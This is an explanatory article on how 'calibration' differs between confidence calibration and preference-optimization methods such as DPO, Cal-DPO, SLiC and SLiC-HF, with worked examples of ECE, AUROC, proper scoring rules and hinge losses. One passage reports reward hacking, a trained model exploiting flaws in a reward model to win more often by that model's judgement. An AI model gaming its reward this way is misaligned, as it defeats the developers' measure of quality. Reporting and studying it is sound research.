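# Confidence calibration versus reward-scale and likelihood calibration in preference optimization

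## What confidence calibration means and what preference optimization trains

Preference optimization is a family of methods for fine-tuning language models on comparisons between responses. People or other models mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes the model more likely to produce responses of the preferred kind. Developers usually apply it after a model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Calibration is an older term from statistics. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is usually considered well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

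Papers on preference optimization also use the word "calibration", often for something other than confidence calibration. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "calibrated" version of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used preference optimization method. At the end of its review of related work, the paper says that earlier work on language models was about whether "the model's assessed confidence scores" agree with the chance of being correct, while its own focus is on "calibrating the learned implicit rewards" to match ground-truth rewards. An implicit reward measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a response compared with the model before training, so a false answer can have a high implicit reward.

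Some papers mix different meanings of "calibration". *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) lists sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) in the same table as temperature scaling and label smoothing, which are standard treatments for overconfidence, and describes the fault that SLiC corrects as poorly calibrated sentence-level confidence. But the paper that introduced SLiC, *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022), describes a ranking problem, in which model probabilities "often do not accurately rank-order generated sequences by quality". More recently, *P²-DPO* (2026), on models that describe images, uses a "calibration loss" to raise a "confidence gain", the log ratio between a response's probability given a clear image and its probability given a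 degraded one. This loss does not depend on how often the model's answers are correct. A report of "better calibration" after preference optimization may therefore not be based on any measurement of confidence.

### Confidence and its sources

Confidence here means a number from 0 to 1 that a model attaches to its answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the standard definition of confidence calibration: for every c, a fraction c of the answers with confidence c is correct. Of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The definition only makes sense over many questions, because a single correct or incorrect answer can't show whether 0.8 was the proper confidence.

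One source of confidence is the answer probability, the probability that the model gives an answer, normalised over the available answers. For a question with options A to D, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, compute it as

confidence in A = π(A|x) / (π(A|x) + π(B|x) + π(C|x) + π(D|x)),

where x is the prompt with its options and π(A|x) is the probability that the model writes "A" next. The letters matter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out that without visible options the probability of an answer spreads over its paraphrases: "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" compete with each other although both are right. Normalising matters too, because some probability always leaks to text that is not an option. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When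 You're Wrong*, compared normalised with raw probabilities on classification tasks and found that the normalised ones separated right from wrong answers better for every model and task they tried.

Open-ended questions have no list of options, so Kadavath and colleagues have the model propose an answer, show the answer back to it, and measure the probability that it labels the answer true, which they call P(True). Xie and colleagues ask for "Yes" or "No" instead and divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Both methods turn the open question into a two-option one, but they measure how the model judges an answer rather than how it produces one. Kadavath and colleagues found this judging harder for models than ordinary true/false questions, since models tend to judge their own samples plausible.

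The remaining common source is verbalized confidence, which the model states in its text, such as "8 out of 10" or "0.85". It needs no access to token probabilities, so it works on commercial models that don't expose them. Its weakness is that the number is generated text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that such expressions partly imitate how people write about certainty in the training data.

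These sources of confidence can disagree about the same answer, and each also changes with the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four question-answering datasets. It held each answer, its verbalized confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring the answer's token probability (averaged over its tokens, not normalised over options). The mean probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that originally produced the answer. With the bare question, the models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset; with the original prompt, they looked overconfident in all 20. A study that compares a model before and after preference optimization therefore has to keep both the source of confidence and the prompt the same, or it may measure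 the effect of the prompt instead.

### Expected calibration error and AUROC

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of answers with similar confidence:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|.

Take ten answers, sorted by confidence, with the upper five in one bin and the lower five in another. In the upper bin the confidences are 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.92, and all but the last answer are right. Mean confidence is 0.95 and accuracy 0.80, a gap of 0.15. In the lower bin they are 0.78, 0.77, 0.75, 0.73 and 0.72, and only the answer at 0.78 is right. Mean confidence is 0.75 and accuracy 0.20, a gap of 0.55. Each bin holds half of the answers, so

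ECE = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.35.

That is a badly overconfident model. Its average confidence is 0.85 and half of its answers are wrong.

The same model's confidence scores nonetheless separate its right answers from its wrong ones very well. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this separation. It equals the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in all but one pair, where it has 0.78 and the wrong answer has 0.92, so AUROC is 24/25, or 0.96.

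Lowering the upper five confidences by 0.15 and the lower five by 0.55 preserves the order of the ten, so AUROC stays at 0.96, but mean confidence now equals accuracy in both bins and ECE drops to zero. Conversely, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer has zero ECE but cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The table also includes the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better.

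| Confidence attached to the same ten answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Upper five lowered by 0.15, lower five by 0.55 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 for every answer (a single bin) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Calibration and discrimination are also separate in real models. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that verbalized confidence from four models had an ECE between 0.16 and 0.27. Fitting a non-decreasing map from stated confidence to observed accuracy reduced ECE to between 0.005 and 0.032, but no such map could fix the stated numbers' weak discrimination, an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60. Geng and colleagues distinguish relative confidence scores, which put answers in the right order, from absolute ones, which match real accuracy. Confidence calibration refers only to the absolute property.

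ECE also has a practical weakness, because its value depends on how predictions are binned. Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions into each bin. Comparing ECE values across papers therefore requires some care.

### Proper scoring rules

ECE is used to evaluate a trained model. Training needs a loss, and the losses that favour honest probabilities are called proper scoring rules. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines scoring rules as rewards that a forecaster maximizes, so reversing the sign turns them into losses. Such a loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the reported probability is the true one, and strictly proper if no other report achieves that minimum.

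Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the standard example. It charges −log p when the event happens and −log(1 − p) when it does not, where p is the reported probability. If the true probability is q, the expected loss is

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

Let q be the true probability and p the reported one. Setting the derivative of the expected log loss, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), to zero gives p = q. With q = 0.7, the average log loss (in natural logarithms) is 0.611 for a report of 0.7, 0.693 for a report of 0.5, and 0.765 for an overconfident report of 0.9. The excess over the minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and reported distributions, which measures how far apart they are and is zero only when they are equal.

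Some plausible-looking losses fail this test. Suppose the loss is the distance between report and outcome, which is 1 − p if the event happens and p if it does not. With q = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1. A model trained on this loss would minimize it by reporting p = 1 for an event that fails to happen 30% of the time.

The Brier score is also strictly proper, and its decomposition explains the ordering in the table above. *Calibration in Context* (2026) writes the expected value of any proper score as miscalibration minus discrimination plus the uncertainty of the outcomes. The constant report of 0.5 has no miscalibration and no discrimination, so its score of 0.25 comes entirely from uncertainty. The shifted confidences score better because they discriminate. The original confidences discriminate just as well but score worst because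 their miscalibration is larger than their discrimination.

A proper loss does not guarantee calibrated results on new questions. Guo and colleagues observed that once a network classifies almost all of its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further just by becoming more confident, and that this makes it overconfident on test data. They prefer to correct this with temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities) by one number, chosen to minimize log loss on held-out examples. Dividing by a number above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and dividing by a number below 1 raises it. The highest-scoring option stays the same, so the model's answers and accuracy do not change.

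Properness also doesn't determine which event the probability describes. Log loss on the next token favours probabilities that match the true frequencies of text, while log loss on whether an answer is correct favours confidence calibration. DPO also minimizes log loss, but on a rater's choice between two responses.

### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model should not just reproduce the frequencies of its training text. It gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should be aware of the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers. On this view, training should steer response probabilities toward what people like, and those probabilities need not also represent the model's beliefs. Most of the tension with confidence calibration starts here, because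 using answer probability as a measure of confidence treats the same numbers as beliefs.

The data are preference pairs. Each consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). In the usual set-up both responses come from the model as it stands after supervised fine-tuning, and human labelers pick one. To turn the choices into something a model can learn from, researchers mostly assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

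P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred over the other. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so we can infer only reward differences within a prompt from preference data, not the absolute level of the reward.

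Before DPO, the standard procedure was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It fits a separate reward model to the pairs and then trains the language model to maximize

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model being trained, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The coefficient β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref. Without the penalty, the best π would put all of its probability on the response with the highest reward.

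With the penalty, the best policy has an exact formula:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses to the prompt, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula follows from rewriting the objective as β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π_opt). Only the KL term depends on π, and it is zero exactly when π equals π_opt.

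Suppose there are only two possible responses, with reference-model probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and rewards of 1 and 0, and that β is 0.5. Multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) gives 0.6 × e² = 4.43 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. Their sum, Z, is 4.83, so the optimal probabilities are 0.92 and 0.08. In real language, Z is a sum over every text the model could write, which nobody can compute, so the formula was of little direct use.

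Rafailov and colleagues got around Z by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing beyond the probabilities of the two responses under two models:

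DPO loss = −log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

The quantity β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward of a response. It is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. The reward margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. At the start of training, π and π_ref are identical, so every implicit reward is zero, the predicted preference is 50% for every pair, and the loss is log 2. The gradient of the loss has two parts, one that raises the log probability of the chosen response and one that lowers that of the rejected response. Both are proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong ordering, which is one half at the start and falls to about 0.02 once the margin reaches 4.

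The loss depends only on the margin. Implicit rewards of 1 and −1 give the same loss as −1 and −3, although in the second case training has made both responses less probable. When Xiao, Yuan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO, the implicit rewards of the chosen responses fell below zero while the margin kept growing, even though the loss pushes the chosen response up. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards differing only by a constant for each prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, so dropping the constant changes neither. But the true reward can't be recovered without it. In the two-response case, the true rewards were 1 and 0, while the implicit rewards at the optimum are 0.21 and −0.79. The margin is exactly right, but both values are too low by 0.79, which is β log Z.

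The DPO loss is a log loss, so it is proper for the event it predicts, which is that a rater prefers one response to another. If 80% of raters prefer a fluent, assured response to a hesitant one, the expected loss on that comparison is lowest at a margin of log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, whether or not the fluent response is true. Xie and colleagues explain, in terms of maximum likelihood (the principle behind log loss), that supervised training fits the probabilities of outputs while DPO fits the probabilities of preferences. This difference follows directly from the formula, but their further claim that DPO must make a model overconfident needs a separate argument about what happens to the answer probabilities.

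### Four meanings of calibration

"Calibration" can refer to four different properties. Confidence calibration means that a model's confidence matches its rate of correct answers. Sequence-likelihood calibration, as in SLiC, means that better responses to a prompt get higher likelihood. Preference-probability calibration means that when a model predicts preferences with probability p, raters agree in a fraction p of those pairs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a short program for checking this, which sorts predicted preferences into ten bins and compares each bin with the recorded choices, as ECE does for answers. Reward-scale calibration, as in Cal-DPO, means that the implicit reward equals a target reward in absolute terms. The Cal-DPO paper leaves β out of the implicit reward and divides the target by β instead, which is equivalent.

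Likelihood ranking compares responses to the same prompt, while confidence calibration pools answers to many prompts, which accounts for much of the difference between them. Achieving one perfectly can rule out achieving the other. Suppose each question has one correct answer and one wrong answer, and the correct one counts as better. A model with perfect confidence calibration is wrong on 30% of the questions it answers with confidence 0.7, and on each of those it gives the worse answer the higher likelihood. A model that always ranks the two answers correctly is never wrong, so any confidence below 1 is too low.

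| Sense | Quantity adjusted | Target | Within one prompt or across prompts | Metric that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | Confidence in an answer | Share of correct answers at that confidence | Across prompts | ECE |
| Sequence-likelihood calibration | Likelihood of a response | Order of the responses by quality | Within one prompt | Agreement between the likelihood ranking and the quality ranking |
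| Preference-probability calibration | Predicted probability that raters prefer one response to another | Share of raters who do | Each prediction within one prompt, the check across prompts | ECE computed on preference pairs |
| Reward-scale calibration | Implicit reward of a response | Value of a target reward | One response at a time, on a scale shared across prompts | Squared difference between implicit and target reward |

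## Sequence likelihood calibration: ranking likelihoods by quality

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) comes from research on summarization and similar tasks, in which a model reads an input and writes a short text. Researchers usually train such models by maximum likelihood, which raises the probability of the reference text, such as a human-written summary of an article. If every article had hundreds of human summaries, a model could learn how often people write each kind, and Zhao and colleagues grant that these frequencies would calibrate its probabilities. Most datasets, however, have a single reference per input. A model trained on them learns to give plausible summaries a high probability but gets no direct information about which of two is better.

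Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, measured how poorly a model's probabilities rank its outputs by quality. They had BART, a widely used summarization model, generate several candidate summaries for each article in the CNN/DailyMail news dataset. They then compared the best and worst candidates by ROUGE, a score that counts the words and phrases a text shares with the reference. BART gave the better candidate the higher probability in 54.8% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Over 16 candidates per article, the average rank correlation between BART's probabilities and ROUGE was only 0.05.

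This matters when the model generates text. Beam search, the usual method in these tasks, keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by one token, retains the most probable results and repeats. It then outputs the most probable complete text. A wider beam considers more texts and tends to find more probable ones, which should also be better if probability tracks quality. But with BART, ROUGE-1 (the overlap in single words) fell from 44.29 at a beam width of 4 to 42.79 at a width of 100.

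As workarounds, developers tuned the beam width on held-out data, blocked repeated phrases, and applied length normalisation, which divides a text's log probability by a power of its length to reduce the bias toward short texts. Zhao and colleagues tried to make these workarounds unnecessary by changing the model's probabilities.

### Candidates, similarity and the loss

SLiC adds a third stage of training after pretraining and fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model first generates a set of candidates for each input in its training set (15 in most experiments). SLiC scores each candidate by its similarity to the reference, then trains the model further to bring the ranking of the candidates' likelihoods closer to the ranking of their scores. Because the model generates all the candidates before this further training starts, SLiC takes less compute than reinforcement learning, which requires generating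 new texts throughout training.

The similarity score uses the model's own hidden states, the vectors that its decoder computes for each token. For every span of n tokens in the candidate, the method finds the closest span in the reference by cosine similarity. The average of these best matches is a precision, P_n. The same search from the reference's side gives a recall, R_n, and the two combine into

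F_n = 2 × P_n × R_n / (P_n + R_n).

The score s is the sum of F_n over spans of 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens. A candidate that covers only half of the reference might have a precision of 0.9 but a recall of 0.5, which gives an F_n of 0.64.

Zhao and colleagues chose hidden-state similarity over ROUGE, which BRIO uses, because it takes the input into account, needs little computation, and differs from their evaluation metric, which lowers the risk of overfitting to that metric. Even with ROUGE as the evaluation metric, training on hidden-state similarity improved the overall score by 3.20%, almost as much as the 3.26% from training on ROUGE itself. Token embeddings, which ignore context, improved it by only 1.64%.

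The full training loss is a calibration loss plus a weighted regularisation loss. The regulariser is either cross-entropy on the reference text or the KL divergence between the new model and the fine-tuned one at each token of that text. Zhao and colleagues compared four calibration losses. Below, y_+ is the candidate with the higher similarity, y_− is the one with the lower, and P is the model's probability for a whole text. The 2022 paper writes the margin δ as β, but it is unrelated to the β in DPO.

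- Rank loss: max(0, δ − log P(y_+|x) + log P(y_−|x))
- Margin loss: max(0, δ × (s(y_+) − s(y_−)) − log P(y_+|x) + log P(y_−|x))
- List-wise rank loss: the sum over all i < j of max(0, δ × (j − i) − log P(y_i|x) + log P(y_j|x)), where y_1 is the most similar candidate, y_2 the next, and so on
- Expected-reward loss: −(the sum over i of s(y_i) × P(y_i|x)) / (the sum over i of P(y_i|x))

Suppose that δ is 10, the value in the final SLiC runs, and that the better of two candidates has a log probability of −12 and the worse one −10. The rank loss is then 10 + 12 − 10 = 12. Training raises the better candidate's log probability and lowers the worse one's until they are 10 apart, for example at −6 and −16, where the loss is zero. The loss stays positive until the gap reaches 10, even if the better candidate is already ahead. At −10 and −14, for example, the gap is 4 and the loss is 6.

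A gap of 10 in log probability makes the better candidate about 22,000 times as likely as the other. On a multiple-choice question, the same gap would put nearly all of the answer probability on one option. The loss is also zero at log probabilities of −30 and −40, where both candidates have become far less likely. Like the DPO loss, it depends only on the difference, so only the regulariser can control the absolute log probabilities.

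The other losses treat the same pair differently. If the two similarity scores are 2.4 and 1.9, the margin loss with the same δ requires a gap of 10 × 0.5 = 5, so candidates of nearly equal quality need only a small gap. The list-wise loss, taken from BRIO, requires a gap of 10 between neighbours in the ranking and 20 between first and third place. BRIO's original version length-normalises the log probabilities and uses a much smaller margin, 0.001 on CNN/DailyMail. The expected-reward loss has no margin. The model's probabilities for the two candidates, normalised to sum to 1, are 0.12 and 0.88, so the expected similarity is 0.12 × 2.4 + 0.88 × 1.9 = 1.96. It reaches its maximum of 2.4 when the better candidate has all the probability.

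### Order or absolute similarity

Zhao and colleagues tested these choices on a 500-million-parameter model and four summarization datasets: CNN/DailyMail, XSUM (one-sentence summaries of BBC articles), RedditTIFU-long (informal stories) and SAMSum (chat dialogues). They measured improvement over the fine-tuned model with a score that combines three kinds of ROUGE across the four datasets.

| Calibration loss | What sets the required gap in log probability | Improvement |
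|---|---|---|
| Rank | A constant | 4.27% |
| Margin | Difference in similarity | 3.63% |
| List-wise rank | Difference in rank | 3.49% |
| Expected reward | No required gap | 3.47% |

They infer from the rank loss's lead that the relative order of the candidates matters more than the absolute value of their similarity. The comparison with the margin loss supports this, since the two losses differ only in whether the size of the similarity difference counts. The list-wise loss fits less well, because it also ignores absolute similarity but did slightly worse than the margin loss. The rank loss also had the lowest ROUGE-1 of the four on RedditTIFU-long. All four losses clearly improved on fine-tuning alone, and that result is much firmer than the ranking of the four losses.

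If the inference is right, "calibration" in SLiC means nearly the opposite of confidence calibration, which depends on absolute values. SLiC ignores the absolute values of both the similarity scores and the likelihoods. It uses the scores only to sort the candidates, and any likelihoods in the right order with large enough gaps satisfy the loss. The closest confidence metric is AUROC, computed over the candidates for one input. SLiC was meant to address probabilities that didn't match the range of texts people would write, but its solution doesn't restore that match.

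The regularisation results support the same conclusion. With the rank loss, the improvement was 4.09% with KL regularisation, 4.06% with cross-entropy and 3.48% with no regularisation, which is about 85% of the gain with KL. So most of the improvement in the summaries came without any term that tied the probabilities to the reference texts or to the earlier model. BRIO, however, reports that a model trained with its list-wise loss alone could still rank summaries but could no longer write them, and it adds cross-entropy to preserve that ability.

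### Beam width and length after calibration

A better ranking should remove the penalty for wide beams, and it largely did. These ROUGE-1 scores are from the 2022 SLiC paper. The fine-tuned models had the help of length normalisation, while the SLiC models, trained here with the expected-reward loss, did not.

| Dataset and model | Beam 1 | Beam 2 | Beam 5 | Beam 10 | Beam 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
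| CNN/DailyMail, fine-tuned | 45.11 | 44.54 | 44.78 | 44.58 | 44.33 |
| CNN/DailyMail, SLiC | 45.72 | 46.46 | 46.72 | 46.81 | 46.90 |
| XSUM, fine-tuned | 46.18 | 46.94 | 47.26 | 47.29 | 47.13 |
| XSUM, SLiC | 46.71 | 47.46 | 47.88 | 47.83 | 47.83 |
| RedditTIFU-long, fine-tuned | 27.78 | 27.75 | 26.88 | 25.51 | 24.10 |
| RedditTIFU-long, SLiC | 30.00 | 30.24 | 30.25 | 30.31 | 30.02 |
| SAMSum, fine-tuned | 52.86 | 53.42 | 53.47 | 53.70 | 53.74 |
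| SAMSum, SLiC | 54.24 | 54.68 | 54.78 | 54.63 | 54.74 |

Quality rises at every step with the number of candidates only on CNN/DailyMail, although Zhao and colleagues describe the rise as monotonic. On the other datasets, scores rise up to a beam of about 5 and then stay roughly level. The effect is clearest on RedditTIFU-long, where the fine-tuned model lost 3.7 points between the narrowest and widest beams and the SLiC model lost nothing. BRIO shows a similar change. After training with its combined loss, ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail rose from 47.78 to 48.23 between beams of 4 and 100. Training also raised the rank correlation between probability and quality from 0.05 to 0.18, which is still low.

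After SLiC, length normalisation made almost no difference to the overall score. Removing it lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 5.15%, whereas the SLiC model improved on the fine-tuned baseline by 3.42% with length normalisation and 3.31% without it. Phrases repeated back to back also became rarer, appearing in 0.90% of the fine-tuned model's RedditTIFU-long summaries and 0.03% of those from the SLiC model without length normalisation.

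The gains held for models from 50 million to 2 billion parameters, and on CNN/DailyMail they were larger than those from a tenfold increase in model size. A SLiC model with 200 million parameters and a beam of 10 scored 46.26 on ROUGE-1, while the fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model scored no higher than 45.52 at any beam width.

### Human preferences in place of similarity

Similarity to a reference has an obvious ceiling, because a summary that improves on the reference loses points for being different. The rank loss, however, needs only to know which of two texts is better. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, let human preferences decide ("HF" stands for human feedback). Their loss is

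max(0, δ − log P(y_+|x) + log P(y_−|x)) − λ log P(y_ref|x),

where y_+ is now the preferred text, y_ref is a reference summary or the model's own best candidate, and λ is the weight of the regulariser. They set δ to 1 and worked with summaries of Reddit posts, for which an earlier project had collected 64,000 human comparisons of summaries from other models.

They built the pairs in two ways. The direct method trains on the human comparisons as they are. It is almost as simple as fine-tuning, but the texts come from other models and may be unlike anything the trained model would write. In their runs, the summaries kept getting longer as training continued, so they had to choose a good checkpoint along the way.

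The second method, sample-and-rank, samples eight summaries of each post from the fine-tuned model and evaluates them with either a ranking model or a reward model. The ranking model compares two summaries at a time in a knockout tournament, which produces seven pairs. The reward model scores each summary separately by the probability it assigns to the label "Good". The ranking model matched human choices in 73.2% of held-out comparisons and the reward model in 71.3%.

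Before preference training, the 770-million-parameter model's summaries beat the human-written references in 45% of comparisons. Further fine-tuning on the best of eight samples raised this to 65%. The direct method reached 83%, and sample-and-rank with the ranking model reached 86%. The same ranking model that labelled the training pairs also judged these comparisons, which favours sample-and-rank. But human raters also strongly preferred SLiC-HF. Shown four summaries of each of 100 posts, they chose the SLiC-HF summary as best 73% of the time, the reference 13%, and each of the two fine-tuned models 5%.

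Zhao and colleagues compared SLiC-HF with RLHF using existing summaries from a 6-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the much smaller SLiC-HF model in 66% of comparisons when its pairs came from the ranking model. They preferred it in 56% when the pairs came from the reward model, but that preference was not statistically significant. The SLiC-HF summaries were also somewhat longer, at 37 or 38 words against 33, and the two approaches performed about equally when length was held constant. The practical advantage of SLiC-HF was therefore mostly its lower memory use. Reinforcement learning of this kind keeps four models in memory (the one in training, a frozen copy, a reward model and a value model that estimates future reward), while SLiC-HF needs only one.

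### The hinge loss in current practice

DPO appeared in the same month as SLiC-HF, and later work mostly treats the two as variants of one method. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* that both fit a classifier to preference pairs. DPO is a logistic regression, while SLiC is almost a support vector machine, a classifier that only tries to put each example on the correct side of a boundary by some margin. Unlike logistic regression, a support vector machine does not estimate a probability. The expected hinge loss on a pair of summaries is lowest when their log probabilities differ by exactly δ, whether 60% or 95% of raters prefer the same one.

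Liu and colleagues also added the reference model to the hinge loss by replacing each log P with DPO's log ratio. With the same training pairs, this version performed about as well as DPO's loss. On the Reddit summaries, the plain hinge loss won more often according to their reward models but less often according to a separate large language model acting as judge. They interpret this as reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward model.

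Normalising by the reference model makes the loss rank implicit rewards instead of likelihoods, so its goal is no longer to make better texts likelier than worse ones. In the earlier pair, the better text starts with a log probability of −12 and the worse one with −10. If δ is 1 and training moves them to −11.4 and −10.4, the better text has gained 0.6 and the worse one has lost 0.4. These changes differ by δ, so the normalised loss is zero even though the worse text is still likelier.

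The normalised version has nonetheless kept the old name. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) calls it "the SLiC loss", and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as SLiC-HF. Xiao and colleagues add their reward-scale term to a hinge loss as well as to DPO. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a popular training library, lists the normalised hinge among more than a dozen losses, with DPO's original loss as the default. In that hinge loss, β is the reciprocal of the margin, so a β of 0.1 requires a gap of 10.

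SLiC-HF as a complete method now serves mainly as a baseline. *SimPO* (2024) proposed a rival loss without a reference model and tested both methods in four settings on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to instructions. Win rates corrected for length ranged from 10.9% to 26.9% for SLiC-HF and from 21.5% to 44.7% for SimPO. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) still lists SLiC-HF, at 33.9% compared with 48.2% for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but takes both numbers from the SimPO paper.

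The hinge loss has done better on its own than as part of sequence likelihood calibration. *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the average log probability per token and drops both the reference model and the regulariser. RePO won 51.1% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 66.6% with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, about the same as SimPO with well-chosen settings. Wu and colleagues attribute this result to the hinge's cut-off, which ignores pairs that already have a sufficient gap. The cut-off excluded about half of the data midway through training, and performance fell when they set the required gap too high. They describe the ignored pairs as ones on which the model "is confident in its predictions", although this gap is a difference in average log likelihood and doesn't depend on whether either response is true.

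### Text quality and the missing confidence metric

All of the SLiC results above measure text quality. The 2022 paper reports ROUGE, repetition rates and similar text metrics, and even on its question-answering dataset it scores answers by their overlap with a reference answer. SLiC-HF adds preference judgements, quality ratings and a factuality check. Raters found 96.6% of its summaries consistent with the source post, compared with 94.9% for the fine-tuned model, but this check doesn't compare accuracy with the model's confidence. Neither paper reports ECE, a Brier score, AUROC or any other confidence metric, so neither tests whether a model's likelier answers are correct more often, or as often as its probabilities imply.

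BRIO measures ECE for individual tokens. Liu and colleagues used an alignment tool to mark each token in each model's summaries as correct or incorrect by comparison with the reference summary, then compared these labels with the model's token probabilities.

| Dataset and model | ECE | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, BART | 0.410 | 0.371 | 0.737 |
| CNN/DailyMail, BRIO | 0.272 | 0.427 | 0.665 |
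| XSum, PEGASUS | 0.237 | 0.469 | 0.699 |
| XSum, BRIO | 0.142 | 0.474 | 0.588 |

BRIO's ECE is 33.6% lower on CNN/DailyMail and 39.9% lower on XSum. On XSum, accuracy hardly changed and nearly all of the improvement came from lower confidence. This is evidence that training a model to rank whole texts can go together with better-calibrated token probabilities, at least when the training also includes cross-entropy, as BRIO's did. But a token counts as correct only if it matches the reference summary, so a good paraphrase counts as an error, and XSum's references sometimes contain information that is not in the article.

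## Preference probabilities: what a calibrated reward margin predicts

The log loss used in reward modeling and DPO estimates the probability that a rater will prefer one response to another, whereas SLiC's hinge loss does not estimate a probability. The log-loss estimate can be well or badly calibrated in the ordinary statistical sense.

### Logistic regression on reward margins

Logistic regression is the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It computes the log odds of the outcome, log(p/(1 − p)), and converts them into a probability p with the function σ. In reward modelling the outcome is whether a rater prefers response y_1 to response y_2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, as Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, write it, the log odds are the difference between two rewards:

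log(p / (1 − p)) = r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2).

Developers fit the rewards by minimizing −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the recorded choices, the usual logistic regression loss. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, derives the DPO loss by substituting DPO's implicit reward into this formula. Reward modeling and DPO therefore use the same regression. A reward model outputs the reward directly, while DPO computes it from the probabilities that two language models assign to the response.

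Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, the fitted probabilities match the true ones. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer response A to response B. The expected loss at a reward margin of m in favour of A is

L(m) = −0.7 log σ(m) − 0.3 log σ(−m).

It is lowest where σ(m) = 0.7, which gives m = ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

Whether response A is true affects the margin only through raters' choices. Raters who check facts will choose true responses more often.

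Only reward differences affect these predictions, so, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, the reward of a single response is not the probability that the response is correct. Estimating that probability requires fitting a separate map from rewards to observed correctness.

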